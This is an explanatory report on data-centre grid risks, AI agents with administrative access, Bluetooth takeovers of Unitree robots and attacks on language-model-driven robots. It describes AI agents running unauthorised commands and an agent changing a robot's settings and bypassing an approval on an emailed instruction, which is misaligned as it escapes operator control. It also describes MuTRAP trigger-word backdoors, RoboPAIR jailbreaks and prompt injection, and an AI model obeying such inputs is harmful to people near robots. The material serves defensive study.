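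The nearest power station showed no relevant effect, because the surrounding network spread the swing over many lines and transformers. These measurements are enough to count swings in data-centre demand as "seen in the field", but they do not show that the swings have damaged a generator. Some fast oscillations may also go undetected. PNNL's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), a study from a US national laboratory, finds that common grid monitors track slow oscillations well but fast ones poorly.

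Data centres can also disturb the grid by switching to backup power. On 10 July 2024, a power line in Virginia suffered six faults within 82 seconds. Protective equipment at data centres responded by disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid, according to NS Energy's *NERC on Data Centres and Grid Voltage Disturbances*. This left the grid with a surplus of electricity, though not a dangerous one. Henry's *Large Load Risk* reports that the same thing happened in Virginia on 22 July 2026 with about 3,000 megawatts. ERCOT has calculated that losing 2,000 to 2,600 megawatts of demand at once could destabilise the smaller Texas grid.

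NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, issued its highest level of alert in May 2026. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asks grid companies to take seven actions, including modelling data centres more accurately, recording how they behave during faults and setting up direct communication with them. NERC required the companies to report on their progress, but not to take the actions.

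SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that grid models could not predict how 77% of the data-centre demand that NERC examined would behave during a disturbance. In November, NERC and the large regional grid operator PJM sent separate proposals to the US energy regulator, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

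### Ways to smooth the demand

Meta keeps its GPUs busy during the pauses. A small program performs useless calculations whenever the main job leaves room, and it can raise a GPU's power draw by almost 800 watts. Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the power swings on a very large training cluster while slowing the job by less than 3%. The program wastes electricity, and it depends on a single software setting that an intruder or a careless engineer could leave off.

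Hardware can store energy instead of wasting it. Jensen and colleagues say the capacitors in Nvidia's GB300 system can smooth power changes lasting up to about 60 milliseconds, but many pauses in training last longer. Their design, EasyRider, adds a battery to each rack. The battery charges when the GPUs suddenly need less power and discharges when they need more. In a test, the power drawn from the grid changed gradually over tens of seconds instead of suddenly dropping by 80%. The smoothing works without software, which only manages the battery's charge over longer periods. But the researchers tested a ten-kilowatt prototype, and modern AI racks draw more than 100 kilowatts.

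One large battery could smooth power demand for the whole site, but the swings would still strain the wiring inside the building. The control system must react quickly. If demand rises and falls every 2.5 seconds and the battery responds 1.25 seconds late, it discharges when it should charge and makes the swings worse. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) calls such batteries promising but says that controlling them is still an open challenge.

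Grid operators could leave the choice of method to data centres and limit only how much their demand may vary. ERCOT has considered setting a limit for each site, which would give data centres more freedom but require difficult studies. New software can change how a site draws power, which could make a study outdated. Zhang and Rose suggest that the grid may need a strict limit for all sites. This would avoid most of those studies, but some data centres might struggle to meet it.

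### Official advice on AI in operational technology

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is advisory and sets out four principles. Operators should understand AI's particular risks, use it in operational technology (OT) only where it is the best solution, set up clear responsibilities and testing, and build in human oversight and a safe way to fail.

Much of the agencies' guidance concerns keeping the AI separate from the equipment. They prefer systems that send data out of the operational technology (OT) network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to the network. They also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. If the AI's performance falls below a set threshold, the system should return to ordinary automation or manual control.

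That requires people who can still run the equipment. The agencies warn that staff may lose these skills if they rely on AI, and suggest training them to check its output against other sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. A model can also become less accurate as equipment and conditions change, so operators should keep testing it, preferably starting away from live equipment.

The agencies advise buyers to make suppliers disclose any AI in their products and to insist on being able to switch it off. Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them apart from actions by staff or other software.

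Google's 2018 design meets some of this advice, since it had operator limits, a local check and ordinary rules to fall back on. But it sent commands from the cloud into the data centre and stopped asking a person to approve each action. With a five-minute cycle, a person would have to approve 288 decisions a day and would probably soon do so without much thought. It seems more useful for people to set the limits and step in when readings disagree or the system approaches a limit, which the guidance allows.

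### AI agents with administrative access

Google's AI chose among settings for known cooling equipment, so engineers could set limits for each one. But a general-purpose AI agent with administrative access to a cluster can write and run its own commands, so engineers cannot list in advance everything it might do.

Some of the commands an AI agent can give in a data centre have physical effects. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes Nvidia software that lets operators and other programs limit a GPU's power draw. An agent with sufficient permissions could change those limits, or start and stop jobs that draw many megawatts. Even an agent with no harmful goal might raise the power limits, or switch off the program that smooths demand, to finish a training run sooner.

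OpenAI says AI agents ran unauthorised commands on its research computers in July 2026. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect companies to use agents mainly in business networks rather than in the controllers that run equipment. That separation is less clear in an AI cluster, where the same administrator account may control both computing jobs and the power they use.

Operators can give each agent its own account with only the rights its task requires, and have a person approve changes to power limits or smoothing. This is practical because these changes should be much rarer than cooling adjustments. No account on the cluster should be able to change the settings of the circuit breakers or emergency temperature cut-offs.

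## Taking over Unitree robots by Bluetooth

Unlike a data centre's pumps and circuit breakers, which are behind locked doors, robots work among strangers, and some accept Bluetooth messages from anyone within range. Researchers have twice used such messages to take full control of robots made by Unitree, the Chinese company behind the G1 humanoid. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the first attack, UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. Olivier Laflamme disclosed the second, UniBLEed, on 27 August 2026. Both attacks count as "shown in a laboratory".

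### A Wi-Fi password that the robot ran as a command

A new robot needs the name and password of its owner's Wi-Fi network before it can connect. Unitree, like many makers, has the owner's phone send them to the robot over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link.

IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that all the affected robots encrypted their Bluetooth messages with the same built-in key, which Makris had published in July 2025. An attacker could pass as an authorised user just by encrypting one fixed word with that key. The robot then sent the network name and password it received to a program that restarts the Wi-Fi, without checking that they were a name and a password. If the attacker put a command in either field, the robot ran it with root rights, which give full control.

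BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* lists these mistakes as four entries, with severity scores from 4.7 to 8.2 out of 10. The shared key and the fixed word have the two lowest scores, although they let a stranger reach the unchecked fields. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from a hacker group in Austin, Texas, notes that properly fixing the login would have been enough to block the attack.

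UniPwn worked on the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. According to NVD (2025), the US government's vulnerability database, all Unitree models use firmware derived from the same code, so both types of robot had the same flaw.

### Could it spread by itself?

A robot taken over with UniPwn has a Bluetooth radio, the shared key and the attacker's command, which is all it needs to attack another. It could look for other Unitree robots in range and infect them without anyone's help. AHA! gives the example of a police robot sent into a hostage situation. The hostage-taker could take control of it, walk it back towards the other robots and infect those too.

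Nobody has reported such an outbreak. The demonstration Makris and Finisterre published only restarts the robot. AHA! graded the flaw as having a proof of concept, meaning that working attack code exists but no attacks are known. GCVE (2025), another public register of flaws, records that CISA gave it the same grade on 30 September 2025.

Unitree handled the report badly. The researchers first contacted the company in May 2025. In July it indicated that a fix might take years, and then it stopped replying. On 29 September, after the disclosure made news, Unitree announced that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates did not fix the flaw.

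Some robots may have stayed vulnerable for much longer. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) covers an investigation in which Benn Jordan ran commands through the Wi-Fi password, apparently using the same weakness.

### Two routes into the G1 EDU

Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 and found two ways to gain root access on the EDU version, which Unitree sells for research and teaching.

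One route, CVE-2026-76639, starts from the robot's own network. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*, explains that an attacker can reach this network through a cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi access point. The G1 has a chatbot to which users can upload files of background knowledge. Its software did not properly check the files' names, which can include a path to a different folder. An attacker could therefore, without logging in, place a program in a folder that another service trusted and get that service to run it as root. The flaw was in ordinary file handling, not in the chatbot's AI model. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity agency, scores it 8.7 out of 10 in its record *CVE-2026-76639* (2026).

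The Bluetooth route, CVE-2026-76640, had to get past stronger protection because each robot now had its own key. AHA! had found UniPwn in G1 firmware up to version 1.4.4, while Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) lists 1.4.5 as the first version affected by UniBLEed, which suggests that Unitree changed the system between the two versions.

The new arrangement depended on Unitree's cloud. A robot gave an encrypted copy of its key to any nearby device, without Bluetooth pairing. Sharing the copy this way is reasonable if only the cloud can decrypt it and does so only for the robot's owner. But the cloud checked only that the person asking had a Unitree account. Accounts were free, so a stranger could get the decrypted key of any G1 EDU within range.

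With the key, Laflamme could make the robot join a Wi-Fi hotspot that he controlled. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that this step again relied on text in the Wi-Fi password that the robot did not check properly. Laflamme then used a buffer overflow to gain root rights. The set-up program stored incoming text in a fixed-size space without checking its length, so the excess overwrote nearby memory that controlled what the program did next. The robot places its programs at random memory addresses to make such attacks difficult, so he used the chatbot flaw to find the right address. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* scores this route 7.7 and rates it complex to carry out.

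| | UniPwn | UniBLEed, Bluetooth route |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | G1 EDU |
| Key | The same in every robot | One per robot, but the cloud decrypted it for any account |
| Way to root | A command in the Wi-Fi name or password | A buffer overflow in Wi-Fi set-up |
| Spread | Described as possible | Tested between two robots in one room |
| First effective step by Unitree | None by 7 October 2025 | A change to its cloud in July 2026 |

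### The July fix and what it left open

In July 2026 Unitree's cloud began to check that an account owned the robot before releasing its key. This blocked the original attack on every G1 EDU at once, without owners having to install anything. It also blocked the self-spreading version, because an infected robot needs a new key for each robot it attacks. With UniPwn, Unitree had no such central point at which to stop an outbreak.

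The change did not repair the robots. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that in late August an attacker could still use the Bluetooth route with an account tied to the robot, or with its key already in hand. Keys collected before July may therefore still be useful. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the attack as needing no credentials, but even before the change it required an account. Any free account was enough then, which is no longer the case. The change to the cloud could not close the chatbot route, because that route works inside the robot.

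According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and it reportedly blocks the attack. As of 4 December, Laflamme had not checked this himself. Owners should install the update, but nobody independent has confirmed that it closes both routes. Whether other Unitree models have the same flaws is also unconfirmed.

Unitree responded much better this time. It fixed the cloud within about two months of the report and paid Laflamme $5,000 for the two flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that he received $6,700 in total for the work. According to Paganini, Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal.

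### The computer that moves the legs

Researchers who use a G1 EDU often run their own planning software on a separate computer from the software that moves the joints. The planner sets goals, such as walking to the door. An attacker who controls only the planner can send the robot to the wrong place, but the movement software may still block an unsafe step.

Both UniBLEed routes reached the Locomotion PC, which handles movement. Хакер reports that this computer controls the motors, camera and speakers, so root access to it amounts to control of the whole robot. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI* that the G1's main processor runs 26 background programs, including the walking controller, the voice service and the video link. UniPwn exploited a Bluetooth service that is part of the same system, so it should have given attackers control over movement too.

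Laflamme says an attacker could then watch and listen through the robot, replace its image-recognition models, switch off collision detection or walk the robot out of the building. The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), enough to hurt a child it runs into. He demonstrated only control of the computer, so the physical harm remains a well-founded prediction. Any stop command that passes through the hijacked computer may also fail, so a robot needs a safety-rated stop that works without that computer.

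A robot on an office network can also attack other machines there. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues installed an AI hacking agent on a G1 and directed it at Unitree's servers. The agent mapped the connections and prepared several attacks. One server rejected its attempt to log in anonymously, and the researchers chose not to use the robot's credentials. The test shows that a robot's computer is powerful enough to run such an agent, but the agent did not break into any server. Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, develops the agent, and the paper recommends defences based on the same technology.

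### What the G1 sent to China

Even a G1 that nobody had hacked was sending data to outsiders. In September 2025 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded the robot's transmissions for ten minutes, reading the data just before the robot encrypted it. Every 300 seconds, without notifying its user, the robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes covering its battery, its orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, the services that were switched on, and the processor load. Mayoral-Vilches traced the receiving servers to China.

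A maker could use most of this for maintenance. It also shows when the robot is working and how it is moving, which a police force or a factory might not want to share.

It would be more serious if the robot also sent out sound and pictures. Mayoral-Vilches's longer report, described earlier, says it does. The joint paper is more cautious and safer to rely on. It describes software that continuously records sound and can stream video to a cloud service, but says the researchers' limited inspection did not confirm that the robot was sending such recordings out.

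Still, the paper's own figures leave something unexplained. A report of 4,600 bytes every 300 seconds comes to

4,600 × 8 ÷ 300 ≈ 123 bits per second.

Yet the researchers measured about 1.03 million bits per second going to the main server, over 8,000 times as much. That would be enough for speech and even low-quality video, but it could also have been a short burst of something harmless. A ten-minute recording is too short to tell which.

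Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that collecting data in this way violates European privacy law, because the robot neither informs users nor asks for their consent. Unitree did not give a substantive response to the findings. Piacente (2026), in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad*, reports that the company stopped responding after a first exchange.

### Is Unitree worse than other makers?

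The number of published flaws is a poor measure of how secure a maker's robots are. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. A G1 costs around $20,000. A maker whose robots outsiders can't buy will have fewer known flaws, whether or not its robots are secure.

The joint paper calls the G1's security the most mature its authors have seen in a commercial robot. I have some doubt about that ranking because the table behind it lists the G1 as having no secrets built into its software, while the same paper reports that the whole fleet shares a key.

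Other companies have made similar mistakes. A 2020 entry in GCVE describes mobile robots from the Danish company MiR whose wireless interface used default logins printed in the manuals. This year INCIBE published three flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog that the American company Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. INCIBE knew of no fix for the flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., they let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its control page without a login, watch its cameras and steer it.

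Shark's robot vacuum cleaners had a flaw much like the one in Unitree's cloud. Each vacuum identified itself to the servers with a digital certificate, but a certificate taken from one could be used to command others in the same server region. In both cases the servers checked that a caller was genuine, but not which robots it was allowed to control. SharkNinja fixed its flaw on the servers in July 2026.

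On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. According to the first results, given in Modern Robotics & A.I., attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 flaws assessed (79%) over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 (65%) could be exploited over a network with no login and no action by the user. Only half of the 255 had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software.

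Like the Unitree count, these figures depend on which robots people chose to test. "No confirmed fix" can also include flaws that a maker has repaired without anyone checking, as may be true of Unitree's September update. The security company VicOne, which helped to build the database, also has products to sell. Its researchers organise the community's Robotic Hacking Village, and on the day of the launch it was due to begin showing robot attacks and its own defences at a trade fair in Osaka, according to HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化*.

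Even so, the evidence is consistent with the individual cases. Missing logins are common in robots, and Unitree's mistakes look ordinary for the industry. Unitree responded poorly in 2025 by staying silent, but it fixed its cloud service quickly in 2026, which compares well with an industry where half of the known flaws have no confirmed fix.

### Defences that would have helped

**A separate key for each robot** would have stopped UniPwn from working on a whole fleet, but UniBLEed shows that the service that issues the keys must be secured just as carefully.

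Checking the input would have mattered as much. A robot that treated the Wi-Fi password strictly as text would have been safe from the published UniPwn attack, even though the key was public.

**Signed updates** protect a robot's firmware, as they do a server's. Unitree encrypted its updates instead, and attackers could get the key material, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026). Anyone who has the key can alter an update and encrypt it again, and the robot will trust it. Signing avoids this problem because the signing key never has to leave the maker. The flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's products in February 2026. According to GCVE's *GHSA-99wf-f9rf-jh8p* (2026), nobody had publicly shown how to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge, so the most likely victim was an owner tricked into installing one.

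An intruder who already has root access is harder to remove. Makris warned that such an intruder could hide a program in the robot's start-up routine and block new firmware without the owner noticing. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, describes how he and a colleague planted persistent code on a Go2 that ran whenever someone pressed a certain combination of buttons on the robot's controller.

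**An isolated network** limits who can reach the robot and what a hijacked robot can reach. It is especially useful for the G1, which sends internal messages, including sound and video, unencrypted over the local network, where other devices can intercept them. But isolation would not have been enough against UniBLEed, which could move the robot onto the attacker's own Wi-Fi. Mayoral-Vilches therefore also advises turning off Bluetooth. Unitree robots have no simple setting for this, and he told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real."

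**A working way to report flaws** made the clearest difference between the two disclosures. The public heard of UniPwn while it still worked. Unitree had disabled the most dangerous part of UniBLEed before the public heard of it, and the reward it paid was less than the price of one robot.

Buyers can ask for all of this before they pay. Piacente reports advice to limit the robots' permissions, insist on signed firmware and review public purchasing contracts. Police forces have particular reason to do so. Makris tried to warn Nottinghamshire Police in England, which was testing a Go2, and said the force ignored him.

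### What European law will require

Two EU laws will make much of this advice mandatory. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products, including robots, that contain software and can connect to other devices. Makers must sell them without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, protect them against unauthorised access, provide security updates and give researchers a contact for reporting problems. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

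Under the Act, most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product has had to alert the authorities within 24 hours. That rule would not have covered UniPwn or UniBLEed, because nobody is known to have used either against a real target. But from late 2027, a maker selling robots in Europe would find it hard to justify telling researchers that a fix might take years.

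The Machinery Regulation deals with physical danger and applies from 20 January 2027. According to HeadTopics, its main point for robots is that their control systems must not create a dangerous situation even if a malicious outsider interferes. It would be difficult to argue that a robot complies if a stranger could switch off its collision detection by Bluetooth.

Neither law does much to protect robots already in use. The main duties of both apply only to products that reach the market after the relevant date and to older products that someone substantially modifies. The Cyber Resilience Act also exempts products made exclusively for defence, so it may not cover military robot dogs.

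### American moves against Chinese robots

The United States has concentrated on where robots come from. In May 2025 the leaders of the House committee on competition with China asked federal agencies to look into Unitree. In September the Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. That investigation could lead to tariffs. According to AHA!'s timeline, Congress had noticed UniPwn by 25 September. Members of both parties have also proposed the American Security Robotics Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots from Chinese makers.

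The case for restrictions rests more on the maker's access to the robots than on the Bluetooth flaws. A G1 carries cameras and microphones, stays connected to servers in China and accepts new firmware from its maker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point out that Chinese law can require companies to give the state access to data. Fixing every flaw would not remove that risk, because the maker can change what the robot does without exploiting one. BeyondMachines reports that the Chinese army has deployed Unitree robots.

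However, nobody has shown that Unitree spied on its customers or planted the flaws. Makris could not say whether they were intentional or careless. A ban would also not fix the Vision 60's open control page, since that robot is American. Universities, including those that look for such flaws, would lose access to an affordable humanoid. If the ban also cut off updates, robots already in American laboratories would become less secure.

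The maker's access is reason enough for a police station or a military base to choose another supplier, even without proof of misuse. In a university laboratory, an isolated network and rules that apply to every maker would address more of the danger that researchers have demonstrated than changing supplier would.

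## Robots directed by language models

The Bluetooth attacks on Unitree's robots relied on mistakes in ordinary software. If a robot takes its orders from a language model, an attacker may not need such a mistake, because changing what the model has learned or what it reads can be enough. Computer scientists at Binghamton University in New York State presented one such attack at the robotics conference IROS 2026, MuTRAP, which hides trigger words in a robot's planning system. They also presented a possible defence, PROTEA, which uses a language model to check the robot's plans. The attacks below all count as "shown in a laboratory".

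### From a request to a list of steps

When somebody asks a kitchen robot to bring an apple to the cutting board and cut it, software first converts the speech to text. A language model then turns the text into a task plan, a list of actions the robot can already perform. Popular Science describes a six-step plan for this request: find the apple, pick it up, put it on the board, find the knife, grab the knife and cut the apple. Other software works out how the arm should move for each step.

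A general-purpose model lacks information about which actions a particular robot can perform. Retraining the whole model for each robot would be expensive, so some developers leave it unchanged on a central server and train only a "soft prompt". This is a short series of numbers that the system puts before every request to steer the model towards suitable plans. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) used soft prompts of up to 64 tokens.

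### A trigger hidden in training

The attacker in MuTRAP either trains the soft prompt or supplies the examples used to train it, without touching the robot or the model on the server. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, argues in Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* that this attack is realistic because many robot companies rely on third parties to train their models.

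Each training example pairs a request with a good plan. The attacker takes some of the requests, adds a trigger word to each and pairs them with a harmful plan instead. Training then adjusts the soft prompt to make this sum as small as possible:

error on normal requests + error on requests with a trigger.

Reducing the first error keeps the robot useful, so its owner has no reason to be suspicious. Reducing the second error makes the model produce the harmful plan whenever the trigger appears. The attacker must then get the trigger into a request, for instance by speaking to the robot.

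Al Nahian and colleagues first used ten trigger words in the style of earlier attacks, such as "cf", but the model learned to react to almost any odd word in the same position. Words that were not triggers set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time, which would soon have exposed the attack. They therefore wrote a program to search for words that the model could distinguish more reliably, which cut the rate to 2.5%. An attacker can also assign a different plan to each trigger. In one test, one word led to cutting a hand and another to putting a cat on a hot stove, both with 99.1% success.

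### What the tests showed

The researchers trained soft prompts for seven openly available models on 5,000 household tasks. The attack scored between 97.3% and 100% when the request contained a trigger. When it didn't, between 99.4% and 100% of the output was free of harmful steps.

The attack score gives partial credit. A plan that includes finding and grabbing the knife but omits cutting the hand still scores two-thirds of a point. But every incomplete plan loses at least a third of a point, so even the lowest score, 97.3%, means that at least about 92% of the plans were complete.

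An owner would probably not have noticed anything wrong in normal use. The researchers ran plans for six ordinary tasks, such as reading a book, in a household simulator. For all five models they tested this way, the altered planner succeeded slightly more often on average than the clean one. Results for individual tasks varied widely in both directions, so the small improvement may be due to chance.

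They also tried the attack on a robot arm mounted on a Segway base, with toy fruit, a toy knife and a plastic hand on the table. When told to "serve apple herical", the robot put the apple on the cutting board, picked up the knife and cut the hand. Popular Science and Gadget give the trigger as "CF" instead of "herical", but describe the same outcome. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* also shows the robot behaving normally without the trigger. This was a demonstration, so it has no success rate.

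The largest models in the experiment had about eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Commercial services usually accept only text and images, so a customer could not load a soft prompt into them and the published attack would not work there. Al Nahian and colleagues left defences for later work. They argue that many triggers make a backdoor harder to detect, because existing detectors look for one dominant trigger, but they did not test this.

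### Checking each step against the earlier ones

A harmful plan can consist of steps that look innocent one at a time. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, give the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with unrelated chores in between. PROTEA looks for such combinations as follows:

1. It removes from the description of the home all objects that the plan does not use.
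2. A language model acting as judge receives the next action, the current state of the remaining objects and the list of earlier actions.
3. If the judge considers the action malicious, the robot stops.
4. Otherwise, another call to the model updates the state of the objects, for instance by recording that the cup contains bleach, and the check moves on to the next action.

By the time the plan reaches the coffee step, the record shows what is in the cup. The judge receives the plan but not the user's request, so MuTRAP's trigger word would not reach it. The method assumes that nobody has tampered with the judge and that the description of the home is correct.

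To test PROTEA, the researchers inserted 91 kinds of harmful behaviour into 750 harmless plans from the household simulator. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler check in which the judge reads the whole plan once. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of malicious plans that the judge caught.

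| Judge | Precision, one reading | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, one reading | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

With these three judges, checking step by step caught no more attacks but raised more false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, nearly a third of PROTEA's alarms were false. The judges flagged a robot for walking towards a bin or for throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous. Altaweel and colleagues think that seeing one action at a time leads these models to predict the worst outcome.

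PROTEA was more useful with three other models, which missed many attacks when they read the plan once. In a single reading, Llama 3.3 caught 79% of malicious plans, while Mixtral and Phi-4 caught about half. PROTEA raised these figures substantially, including in the hardest cases. It also helped with the loss of important things such as keys and phones, the type of harm that was hardest for all the judges to detect.

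False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real home, where almost every plan is harmless. If a check wrongly stopped 5% of harmless plans, a robot with 40 tasks a day would stop twice a day, and its owner might well switch the check off. PROTEA is also slow. Checking a plan took 22 to 26 calls to the model on average, and between 25 and 204 seconds depending on the judge. That delay may be acceptable before a robot starts cooking, but it is far too long for an emergency stop.

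Newer models may be better judges than these. The published demonstration shows a robot carrying out a malicious plan and throwing away medicine. It does not show PROTEA stopping the robot, so it does not establish how well PROTEA works on a real machine.

### Attacks through wording alone

A jailbreak requires only the ability to talk to the system, whereas MuTRAP requires a role in training it. The attacker words a forbidden request so that the model no longer refuses. In 2024 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania automated this for robots with a program called RoboPAIR. Choi explains in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that one language model writes requests, reads the robot's replies and revises the wording, while another checks that the robot could physically carry out each request.

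RoboPAIR succeeded every time against three systems, within days:

| System | What the attackers could see |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Dolphins, a self-driving model in a simulator | All of its code |
| Clearpath's Jackal, a wheeled robot | Part of its code |
| Unitree's Go2, a robot dog | Only its replies |

The researchers got self-driving systems to collide with pedestrians, and they got robot dogs to look for places to set off bombs. The Go2 result is the most worrying of the three because the attackers knew no more about the robot than an ordinary user would.

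In *AI robots can go rogue* (June 2026), Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin School describes similar tests in which robots refused direct commands to hurt someone, but after a change of wording a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as places for an explosive. Barez presents this as recent research with American colleagues. But GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), about a paper Barez co-wrote, attributes a very similar case to earlier work, so these may be the RoboPAIR results rather than new ones.

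Models can also approve dangerous commands that nobody has cleverly reworded. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every model in one set of tests approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The researchers want independent safety certification, as in aviation.

Jailbreaks and backdoors need different remedies. A company that discovers MuTRAP can throw away the soft prompt and train a clean one, which removes the backdoor completely. A company can make jailbreaks harder but can't be sure it has stopped them all, because it can't list every possible wording of a harmful request. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests may have no effect on a backdoor, because the attacker has trained the system to make an exception for the trigger.

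### Misleading signs and models that skip the plan

An attacker can sometimes manipulate a robot without speaking to it. Robots that understand images can also read text in them, so a false instruction on a sign may work like a spoken command. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes CHAI, an attack that searches for the most effective misleading commands when the attacker can inspect the model. False obstacle data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser, can also mislead a planner.

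Other robots are controlled by a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and directly outputs movements, without a written plan. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that Jones and colleagues could use text jailbreaks to make such models produce any movement within their range, often for an extended time. PROTEA in its present form could not check these robots because there is no list of steps to read. A defence has to examine the movement itself or predict its result.

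*ANNIE* (2025), which studies attacks on models of this type, grades safety violations as critical, dangerous or risky by their possible effect on people. This is sensible because the same movement can be harmless or harmful. Barez gives the example of tilting a kettle, which may fill a mug or scald a child's hand.

### How far control by language models has come

In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of four employees with little experience of robots tried to make robot dogs fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use the company's model, Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks and the other completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half the time. Neither robot fetched the ball by itself, although the Claude team's robot could find it and push it around. Because the experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, it gives at best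 a rough idea of the benefit.

Within a year, language models were controlling robots without a human programmer in between. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model was particularly good at picking things up from a table and moved its camera when it needed a better view. It could also direct a humanoid while a much faster controller handled the walking. Soft objects, precise contact and long tasks remained difficult.

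Real robots also posed problems that hardly arise in simulation, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*. In simulation, the model could take extra steps to raise its chance of success. This was harder on a real robot because the model had to respect safety and mechanical limits and respond in time. The simulated tests also relied on examples of successful movements, which are often expensive or unavailable for real tasks.

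### Refusing in chat and complying with an arm

General-purpose language models are trained extensively to refuse harmful requests, but mostly in conversation. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested whether these refusals carry over to robots. They gave seven leading models five dangerous tasks, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner, a power bank in water and a screwdriver in a toaster. The models refused 73% of the time when given the tasks as text requests, but 18% to 25% of the time when controlling a simulated robot, depending on the method of control.

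On a real two-armed robot, six models refused 18% of the 612 trials in which they set the position of the gripper. Three of those models refused 41% of the 252 trials in which they set the angle of each joint. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of its trials on the real robot.

The models sometimes failed to recognise an object, which cannot fully explain why they agreed to dangerous tasks. Even with a list of the objects, they never refused the burner, toaster or power-bank tasks in simulation, although they usually refused them in text. In 174 real runs where a model agreed to put the can on the burner, its notes never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire. The experiment used only one wording for each task, so different wording could change the exact percentages.

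*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) suggests that the control program is partly responsible when a model carries out a harmful act through a robot. The program repeatedly prompts the model for the next movement towards the user's goal, but never has it check whether the goal is acceptable. Grover had GPT-6 Astra control a cheap robot arm in three tasks, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted the harmful act in all 15 trials and completed it in four. The other 11 attempts failed because of clumsiness.

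Grover then showed the same model the opening camera images from each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. The model declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones. This check needs only one extra call and no second model. However, Grover ran it on recorded images, so it is unproven in a working control loop. Because it uses only the opening images, it would also miss a danger that arises halfway through a task. The hazards in the test were also obvious from the instructions.

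A model that can use email and files as well as a robot arm gives attackers another route of attack. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, tested three OpenAI models on 36 simulated tasks. None of the models refused or asked for confirmation, and between 72% and 94% of runs ended in an unsafe outcome. In one task, a planted email led the agent to change a joint's limit in the robot's settings from 320 degrees to 40, which reduced the arm's reach. In another, the robot followed an emailed request to press Enter on a physical keyboard, which confirmed the installation of malicious software and bypassed the approval the agent would normally need.

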